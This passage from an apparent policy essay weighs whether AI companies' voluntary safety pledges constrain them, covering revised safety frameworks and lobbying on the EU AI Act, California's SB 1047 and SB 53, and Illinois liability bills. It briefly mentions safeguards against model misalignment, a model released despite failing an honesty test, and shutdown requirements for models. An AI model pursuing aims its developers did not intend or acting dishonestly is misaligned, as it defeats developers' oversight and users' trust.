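The disputes over OpenAI and Google are less clear-cut. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having "High" cyber capability. Gallagher reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring models in this class to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it said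 it had no robust way to test. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. Nobody outside OpenAI has authority to interpret the framework, so OpenAI's reading prevailed.

The same month, Google updated its Deep Think system, having already faced a dispute over its Gemini 2.5 Pro report. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had run more tests and found the system safe to launch. If Google did run those tests, it may have kept its promise to test, and the complaint is that users had no way of knowing.

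Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to put matching safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a specified dangerous capability. In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0 of the policy. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described the replacement as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though Anthropic still got the best grade. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed the policy at version 3.4.

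Zhang and colleagues report Anthropic's explanation that the old promise ran into collective action problems. One company's pause does not remove the danger if its rivals carry on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure. If he is right, a strict promise that a company enforces on itself can make its risk assessments less trustworthy. METR's policy director, however, worried that without a definite threshold, risk could rise gradually with no single moment that forces a response.

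It is unclear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul pledge. The Seoul text lets a company revise its approach if it publicly explains why, which Anthropic did. But the pledge itself includes the commitment to stop, with no exception for what rivals are doing. In its new policy, Anthropic no longer promises to keep that commitment, though it still could in practice.

OpenAI had made its safeguards partly conditional on its rivals' by updating its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. Such a clause is defensible, because withholding a capability prevents little harm once anyone can get it elsewhere. But each company can then cite a competitor's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own, and the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also judged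 that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that companies often revise their frameworks without recording the changes and the reasons for them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or backed down.

### Where the premise holds

The six Seoul signatories that had promised a framework by a fixed date but published none by December 2025 best fit the premise that the pledge constrains little. IBM and Samsung did slightly better. xAI published a framework but released a model even though it had failed the company's honesty test.

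OpenAI, Google and Meta are in between. They do much of what they promised when it mainly takes staff time, such as red-teaming, reporting and bug bounties, although they might have done a good deal of it without the pledges. Their promises to stop are weak, and none of them is publicly known to have abandoned a valuable model because of one. This doesn't prove the promises are empty, because a company may never have reached a threshold, or may have shelved a model without announcing it.

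For Anthropic, the premise was doubtful until 2026. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous threshold, so it followed its policy and turned on stronger security and jailbreak defences, as Zhang and colleagues recount. Karnofsky's complaint that the policy put staff under enormous pressure also suggests that it constrained the company. Anthropic gave up the pause commitment because it expected that keeping it could become very expensive, and the policy has constrained it less since.

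## Lobbying on the European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a good test of whether signatories resist enforceable rules, because journalists and campaigners have obtained several of the papers that companies and governments sent to officials about it.

The Act mostly regulates uses of AI. It prohibits some practices and puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own rules, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Article 53 covers transparency and copyright, and Article 55 adds duties for the small number of providers whose advanced models pose "systemic risk". Providers are legally bound by these rules whether or not they have signed a pledge.

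### OpenAI's white paper of 2022

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels to discuss the draft Act. According to the Commission's record, they were concerned that the law would count general-purpose systems as high-risk. TIME obtained the record and other documents through freedom of information requests, and Perrigo (2023) reported on them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. A Commission source who knew about the meeting told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

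The company sent its suggestions that September, in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials. OpenAI applauded the EU for taking on AI regulation, then argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It asked for four main changes:

- One draft exempted general-purpose providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking. It proposed to exempt providers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took reasonable measures against it.
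- A European Parliament report would have made a system high-risk if its text could falsely pass for a person's. OpenAI wanted to drop this and rely on the Act's separate duty to disclose AI-generated content.
- Providers would have had to repeat the check that a system meets the Act's requirements after every substantial modification. OpenAI wanted an exception for safety updates, which the provider would have to withdraw if they turned out to do harm.
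- In hiring and education, OpenAI wanted the high-risk label only for systems that make decisions about people, and not for those that help to draft job descriptions or exam questions.

Perrigo wrote that several of OpenAI's amendments reached the "final text", meaning the position the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The EU adopted the law itself in 2024. Parliament's position left out the amendment on human-like text and no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It instead set a shorter list of duties for providers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products. These duties included risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the separate category for foundation models.

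Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign network, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." But Microsoft, Google and the Biden administration had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use. In October 2022, nine months before it arranged the White House commitments, the administration warned that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Because others had made the same argument, the documents are much better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of what its lobbying achieved.

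OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Commenting on a draft is normal, and at least one of the objections was sound, because the clause on misuse did give providers a reason not to investigate.

The white paper described OpenAI's safeguards at length and called its approach "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, complained to Perrigo that companies like OpenAI "say no" when someone proposes to take them at their word and "set that as a regulatory floor".

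I think this is about half right.

OpenAI's proposed exemption would have spared providers the Act's high-risk duties, including traceability and human oversight, if they assessed and mitigated misuse. This would have made two of OpenAI's own practices legal conditions, and a provider that neglected them could have faced the full duties. But the proposed wording did not specify who would judge whether a provider's measures were "reasonable". On labelling, OpenAI went further and accepted a legal duty to do something that it would promise voluntarily the next year. It wrote that the Act's disclosure article could require measures such as watermarking, and that lawmakers could amend the article if necessary.

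OpenAI sent the white paper ten months before it signed its first government pledge, the White House commitments, so it could not have been resisting an enforceable version of a promise it had already made. But in the white paper it was already citing voluntary safeguards as a reason for lighter regulation, before any government had asked it for a pledge. That makes it more plausible that the company later saw pledges as another argument for lighter regulation. A company that sincerely thought regulators should target dangerous uses instead of general models would likely have cited its safeguards too. OpenAI's resistance was the kind in which a company tries to weaken a bill while supporting it in public.

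### The French, German and Italian paper

France, Germany and Italy signed a pledge, the Bletchley Declaration, at the start of November 2023, and by 19 November they had agreed on a joint paper about the AI Act, as Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) reported. Parliament wanted legal duties for foundation models, but the three governments' paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

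Under their plan, each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities and limits and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting the breaches, but only after an observation period of unspecified length and an impact assessment. The three governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", in which the most powerful models would face stricter rules. They argued that the risks lie in applications, not in the technology itself, that the proposed norms were untested, and that European companies needed room to compete.

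This attempt to replace a strict rule with a milder one fits the critics' premise better than OpenAI's white paper does. At Bletchley the three governments had encouraged developers to be transparent and accountable, but a few weeks later they opposed penalties, at least initially, for developers that were not. They did not break the declaration, which left each country free to choose its own approach, and they supported the rest of the AI Act.

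The start-ups Mistral, from France, and Aleph Alpha, from Germany, had lobbied for this position. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that opposes corporate influence in Brussels, compiled the evidence. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had called for more AI regulation in 2022, when he was France's secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Mistral also attended a dinner with President Macron. Stanislas Polu of Dust, another start-up at the dinner, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" announce a policy based on it the next.

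Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the law should regulate applications and not models, which is also the joint paper's central argument. This is good evidence of access and agreement, but weaker evidence that the companies changed the governments' minds, because both governments also had their own reasons to want a national AI champion.

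The governments got only part of what they wanted. In December 2023, the EU settled on two tiers after all, with transparency rules for general-purpose models and stricter duties for those above a threshold of computing power. Corporate Europe Observatory considers this a victory for the industry, because negotiators deleted most of the binding duties that Parliament had proposed. Mistral, whose chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable", signed the Seoul commitments five months later.

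### The Code of Practice

On 10 July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that details the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Providers that don't sign have to prove their compliance some other way. The Code is voluntary but tied to a binding law, so a company that lobbied to weaken it was also lobbying over what the Act would mean in practice.

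Thirteen independent experts began drafting the AI code of practice in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that model providers had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. The reported invitees included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to participants, did not receive the promised minutes. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some outside the industry praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and technical to follow.

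In papers sent to member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that providers must assess to a list of optional ones. The third draft of the Code made that change. In the White House commitments of 2023, both companies had promised to give attention to bias and discrimination when red-teaming their models, so they were resisting an enforceable rule on conduct they had pledged. The identical wording suggests that they coordinated, but it doesn't prove that their request caused the change. The companies also argued on legal grounds that the Code went beyond the Act. If so, the drafters were adding duties that legislators had never approved.

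Much of the other lobbying had nothing to do with the safety pledges. The fiercest dispute was over copyright, which the White House and Seoul commitments don't cover. A requirement for "copyright due diligence" on outside datasets was changed to a requirement to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". One nonprofit representative told the investigators that the industry had also pushed back on external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The investigation attributes no specific demand to Anthropic or OpenAI.

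Both of those companies signed the whole Code, as did Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Euronews (2025) counted 26 initial signatories. According to TechInformed, no Chinese company was among them. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, calling the rest "overreach". Meta refused to sign, arguing that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI" and that the Code would hold back innovation.

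Google and Microsoft therefore lobbied to weaken the Code and then accepted it. Meta's refusal to sign is harder to interpret. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati 2025) argues that companies used the threat of not signing to dilute the Code, because some in the EU measured its success by signatures. It adds that Meta announced its refusal in February 2025, months before the text was final. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the announcement as conditional on significant changes, which would make it a bargaining position. Either way, Meta opposed one method of complying with the Act and is still subject to it. But Meta had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments, and a company could accept the Code's safety chapter while rejecting its copyright rules, as xAI did.

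### The digital omnibus

In late October 2025 the Commission was still saying that it was not considering a pause in the AI Act, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). On 19 November the Commission proposed delaying part of the Act in a "digital omnibus", a package that amends several laws at once.

The industry had asked for a delay. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the proposal with lobbying papers. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest technology companies, wanted the high-risk rules to wait until at least twelve months after the relevant technical standards were available. Meta asked the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the Act. DigitalEurope's request is easier to defend, because companies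 can't prepare properly for a rule before the standards for meeting it exist.

Parliament approved the AI part of the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most duties on stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Liberties, a civil liberties group, noted that a separate proposal to loosen data protection law was still under negotiation in June 2026.

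The omnibus weakened parts of the law but strengthened others. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it added prohibitions and expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. One new ban covers AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The industry also seems to have lost part of the argument over registration. The Commission had proposed ending the duty to register systems that companies themselves had judged not to be high-risk, as two trade associations wanted. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) indicates that the adopted law kept a registration duty in altered form.

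Lobbying for the delay was an attempt to weaken a law that had already passed, but it is poor evidence of safety-washing. The delayed rules cover uses of AI such as hiring, while the White House and Seoul commitments mostly cover the testing and release of advanced models. The EU itself signed the Bletchley Declaration and later postponed its own rules, though the declaration did not require it to have them.

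Meta's positions look more suspicious when taken together. It rejected the Code and asked for a pause in the Act. When the Commission proposed a partial delay, Meta replied that the omnibus "falls significantly short" and called for a "complete overhaul" of Europe's digital rules, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). An overhaul need not mean repeal, and Meta may want a stricter law than its critics suppose. Still, of all the companies in these records, Meta comes closest to raising objections that together would leave no binding rule in place.

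### What lobbying budgets can show

The technology industry declared spending €151 million a year on EU lobbying in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated these totals from the EU Transparency Register. The lower figure of €73 million that LobbyControl published in June 2026 does not indicate a fall, because it covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. Meta declared the most of any company, at €10 million or more.

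Lobbyists report these amounts themselves, in bands, and the register is voluntary. LobbyControl uses the bottom of each band and suspects that many companies declare too little. Some organisations also declare too much. After the two groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, organisations raised their declarations by a total of €2.45 million and lowered them by €23.1 million, and entries worth another €22.2 million disappeared.

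The figures show that the industry has a great deal of money for lobbying and that its declared spending has grown quickly. They do not show how much of it went on the AI Act, because the same budgets pay for lobbying on data protection, competition law and data centres. They also do not show whether a company was asking for a weaker rule or a clearer one. Budgets are a poor guide to access as well, since Mistral had 22 employees in the year its representatives dined with the French president.

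## Lobbying on state AI safety bills in the United States

California's SB 1047 is a better test than the AI Act of whether signatories resist enforceable rules, because it covered much of the same conduct as the Seoul commitments and lawmakers considered it in the same months. The California Senate gave the bill final approval in August 2024, by 29 votes to 9 according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

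### SB 1047 beside the Seoul commitments

Each of the eight numbered Seoul commitments had some counterpart in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The table shows the commitments, as AGORA reproduces them, beside the version of the bill that went to Newsom.

| Seoul clause | What the companies promised | What SB 1047 would have required |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Write a testing procedure before training, test before release, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them |
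| II | Set their own thresholds for intolerable risk | Work to the state's definition of "critical harm" |
| III | Explain how they will reduce risks and secure model weights | Secure the model before training, and take reasonable care to add safeguards before release |
| IV | Not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | Not release a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
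| V | Keep improving their methods | Review the safety protocol every year |
| VI | Follow their frameworks and assign staff and resources to them | Follow the protocol as written, with senior staff responsible |
| VII | Publish how they do all this, except for sensitive details, and share more with trusted bodies | Publish a redacted protocol, and show the Attorney General the full one on request |
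| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 |

The work is similar in both columns, particularly on testing, security and publication. Both texts let companies withhold details for much the same reasons, public safety and commercial secrecy. They differ mainly in who judges what counts as severe harm and who judges whether the company has done enough to prevent it.

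The Seoul pledge was stricter than California's bill on one point: the companies promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control, whereas the bill's prohibition exempted training and testing. Under the bill, a developer would still have had to state in advance when it would shut a model down, including one in training. A company that meant its Seoul promise literally had therefore already accepted a wider ban than the bill's, although it would decide for itself when the ban applied.

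The bill also contained duties that nobody had accepted at Seoul. Developers would have had to be able to halt training promptly and switch off every copy of the model under their control. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and have a senior executive sign a yearly statement of compliance. The bill protected employees who told the state about dangers. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train such a model.

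Under the bill's liability provisions, the Attorney General could seek a penalty if a violation caused injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just above the bill's $100 million minimum, the maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state could also claim damages, and it could seek an injunction before anyone was harmed. Government Technology noted that the bill gave private citizens no right to sue AI companies.

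### OpenAI, Google and Meta on SB 1047

Wiener thought the opposition sent mixed messages. According to the NZ Herald, he told reporters that the heads of Meta, Google and OpenAI "have volunteered to testing and that's what this bill asks them to do". The complaint is fair to a company that objected to compulsory testing, but less fair to one that objected only to the shutdown rule or the customer checks, neither of which it had promised.

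In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI did not mention audits, shutdowns or liability. It objected to California as the enforcer, which would fully answer the charge of safety-washing if OpenAI had been backing an equivalent federal rule. It named three bills in Congress that it supported. As OpenAI described them, one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to AI tools, and the third addressed training workers and teaching children about AI. On that description, none would have required developers to test a model or withhold a dangerous one. OpenAI also wrote that its voluntary commitments had "reinforced our existing practices", which suggests that they had not required much change.

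Meta wrote to Wiener in June, about a month after Seoul. It said it shared his aims but accused him of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. This objection best fits the critics' premise, because it applies to the testing and safeguards themselves. At Seoul, Meta had promised to set thresholds and keep its models below them despite the lack of agreed standards. Meta could reply that a company can experiment under a promise that it polices itself, while under a statute a wrong guess about what is "reasonable" may end in court. That risk is real, but nearly any binding rule on frontier AI written in the next few years would carry it.

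Meta also objected to liability for what people do with models after release. It publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, and it argued that developers would stop doing so if they had to answer for every later use. Under the June draft, the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it (train it further), nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. Yet a model's behaviour can start to change after 50 to 100 training examples. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave Meta's objection some support in *SB 1047*, writing that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across that range of fine-tuning. The final bill kept the figure until a state agency could revise it, but required reasonable care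 rather than a guarantee.

The shutdown rule threatened open models less than its opponents claimed. It covered only copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to shut down copies of Llama that other people had downloaded. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reports that Wiener amended the bill to make this clear, and that opponents kept saying the rule would devastate open-source development.

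Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). (ThePrint attributes a very similar warning to Meta.) A company could say this about almost any strict law, so the warning reveals little about which duties Google objected to. The Markup adds that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little in their long letters about the bill's whistleblower protections. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, supported the bill partly because of those protections. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval, and that the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it.

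Other signatories left the argument to trade groups or stayed out of it. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Amazon, like OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, belonged to TechNet, an association that opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) led another coalition, which asked Newsom in September to veto the bill. It objected mainly to the added customer checks and "kill switches", and to "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". The liability claim was a poor description of the bill by then, because under the final text, courts were to consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care, including how good its safety protocol was and how faithfully it had followed it.

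### Anthropic before and after the amendments

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as drafted, but supported what it called the bill's "safety core". It compared the required safety protocols to the frameworks sixteen companies had promised at Seoul, and said it had applied its own framework to two major launches and found the burden reasonable. It also said private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks without regulation.

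Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement. The draft let the state sue over an inadequate safety plan even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic argued that the field was too young for officials to know what an adequate plan was, and that they might lock in poor practices. It proposed letting the state act before any harm occurred if a company failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, courts would consider the plan's quality only after a catastrophe, when a deficient plan would make the developer more likely to share liability.

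This offer would have made a good part of the Seoul pledge enforceable by legally requiring companies to publish a framework, follow it and be honest about it. But until a disaster happened, each company would still have judged for itself whether its thresholds were in the right place, which is the weakest part of the pledge. Liability afterwards is also a limited deterrent when the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

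Anthropic also asked to abolish the bill's proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to drop the customer checks. It wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, and it wanted to limit whistleblower protection to employees reporting false statements or breaches of the safety plan. Some of these requests concerned duties that nobody had pledged to accept. The whistleblower request is harder to excuse, since outsiders mostly depend on employees to learn whether a company follows its framework. Anthropic argued that the bill's broad wording could encourage leaks of intellectual property that had little to do with catastrophic risk. One researcher at a leading company told Lovely that colleagues working on safety were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter".

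Legislators accepted some of Anthropic's requests in August. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that they removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges. They also tightened the bill by bringing the first compulsory audits forward from 2028 to 2026. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried about audits and injunctions, and it did not ask him to sign.

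Amodei's warning against overly prescriptive legislation, which Yew and Judge cite, comes from this letter. In the next sentence, he wrote that the immaturity of safety science is also a reason to push companies to invest in it. Elsewhere he wrote that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their safety plans, and that without harder incentives they could declare very weak plans and face only public disapproval. Critics of the Seoul commitments had been making the same point since May.

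### Elon Musk's endorsement

Musk, who runs xAI, backed the bill on 26 August, posting "I think California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill" and saying it was a tough call that would upset some people (Fortune, 2024). A post by the owner isn't the same as a company letter, and it came at the very end of the legislative session. Still, xAI has one of the worst records of following its own framework, and its chief executive backed the enforceable rule. xAI therefore resembles the invented company Brock, which skips the tests it promised and supports a law requiring them. The safety-washing charge assumes that companies resist enforceable rules, which doesn't fit xAI's position on this bill.

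### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on recommendations from a group of experts that Newsom had convened. It required the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protected whistleblowers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release from his office. It did not require outside audits. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

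Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September. It said that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". A year earlier, OpenAI had cited the same preference for federal law as a reason to oppose a state bill. The preference alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a company is trying to avoid regulation.

Anthropic's endorsement deserves only moderate credit, for the same reason Calder's did: the company was already publishing its safety policy. SB 53 does prevent it from quietly stopping, but a duty to publish a policy doesn't determine what the policy says, and the following February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

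OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom on 12 August, while SB 53 was before the legislature. It urged California to align state regulation with national and emerging global standards, and warned that some of the roughly 1,000 bills in state legislatures could slow innovation without improving safety. But Congress had not passed national rules for California to align with. That month, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

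New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, which built on SB 53. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson cited the company's collaboration with lawmakers in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties for noncompliance. OpenAI's account could be accurate, since a company may ask for a bill to be narrowed and then help pass the narrower version, but helping at that stage is weaker evidence of support for regulation than backing the original bill.

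### Liability and audits in Illinois

The two companies opposed each other directly in Illinois in 2026. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. This included cases in which a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. The bill did not shield developers that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, but Munis reports that the bill had no means of enforcing this.

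Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar very low, because the law doesn't normally require proof that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities acted intentionally or recklessly. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

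OpenAI had never promised at Seoul to accept liability, so supporting a limit on it didn't contradict the pledge. But under SB 3444, publishing a safety plan would have helped protect a developer from claims after a catastrophe. A company could therefore have used a document that it had promised at Seoul, and whose contents it chose itself, as part of its legal defence. Anthropic, by contrast, had proposed in 2024 that a deficient plan should count against the developer in such a case.

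SB 3444 also makes OpenAI's argument against SB 1047 look worse. In 2024 OpenAI told Wiener that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters for the federal government, but by 2026 it supported a state bill on liability for the same risks. Its views may have changed because Congress had still not acted. It told Munis that it would keep working with states without federal legislation and hoped their laws would inform a national framework. So far, though, OpenAI has objected to state action when a bill would have added to its obligations and accepted it when a bill would have reduced its liability.

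Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported SB 3261 instead. SB 3261 would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection and to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also make them liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. This liability goes beyond what Anthropic already does, although liability for harm to children would probably cost competitors with many young users more than Anthropic.

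Illinois later passed a different bill, SB 315, by Representative Daniel Didech. Senator Scott Wiener's office calls it the first American law to require third-party safety auditors. Outside audits were one of the main duties that SB 1047 added to the Seoul text. In 2024, Anthropic worried that badly designed audits would miss the central safety questions.

The lawmakers behind these laws still support voluntary agreements. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Wiener, Bores and Didech asked the leading companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. They argued that the companies could do this immediately, while governments were still catching up. Unlike the Seoul commitments, their proposed pact would include independent verification.

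### Massachusetts and the overall record

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further than Illinois on outside scrutiny by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, three times as often as SB 1047's annual audits. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over the proposal. Anthropic's recent record makes it the likelier supporter, but the split alone doesn't establish that, and its 2024 letters show that it can favour a bill's aims and still dispute its audit requirements.

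The table shows each company's position on the bills. A dash means that the letters and reports discussed here don't give the company's position, though it may have had one. They don't give any company's position on SB 315.

| Company | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Massachusetts proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
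| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then leaned in favour | Supported | — | Opposed | At odds with Google and OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to align with national standards | Says it worked with lawmakers | Supported | At odds with Anthropic |
| Google | Opposed | — | — | — | At odds with Anthropic |
| Meta | Opposed | — | — | — | — |
| xAI | Supported by Musk | — | — | — | — |
| Microsoft | Officially neutral | — | — | — | — |
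| Amazon | Belonged to a trade group that opposed it | — | — | — | — |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, Musk did not, and Anthropic opposed it only until August. The opponents' positions also differed, as OpenAI wanted a different enforcer while Meta disputed whether anyone could comply. Critics who treat the industry as one actor end up blaming Anthropic for SB 3444, which it fought, or crediting OpenAI with Anthropic's support for SB 53.

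The companies bear some responsibility for this confusion. While Anthropic was negotiating amendments that might have let it support SB 1047, it belonged to TechNet, an association that was lobbying to defeat the bill. TechNet argued that the federal government was already addressing AI safety appropriately, whereas Anthropic told Newsom it feared that Congress would not act in time. Membership doesn't commit a company to every position its association takes, but legislators heard from both Anthropic and TechNet.

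## Federal preemption, campaign money and company calls for regulation in the United States

Congress could override most of these state laws at once through federal preemption. A federal law can either set minimum requirements and let states add stricter rules, or prohibit stricter state rules.

If federal law blocks stricter state rules but sets only weak rules or none of its own, a company that campaigned for a national standard has avoided an enforceable version of its own pledge while appearing to want regulation.

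The usual argument for a ceiling is that companies can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that experience with other digital technologies shows a regulatory patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". That worry is reasonable for the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures but weaker for frontier safety. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical. A company that complies with one has therefore already done most of what the others require.

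### The moratorium of 2025

In March 2025 the leading AI companies sent the White House suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed relief from state rules on frontier models for companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government on security. Google asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier development. Anthropic asked the government to test models for national security risks and did not ask for relief from state rules.

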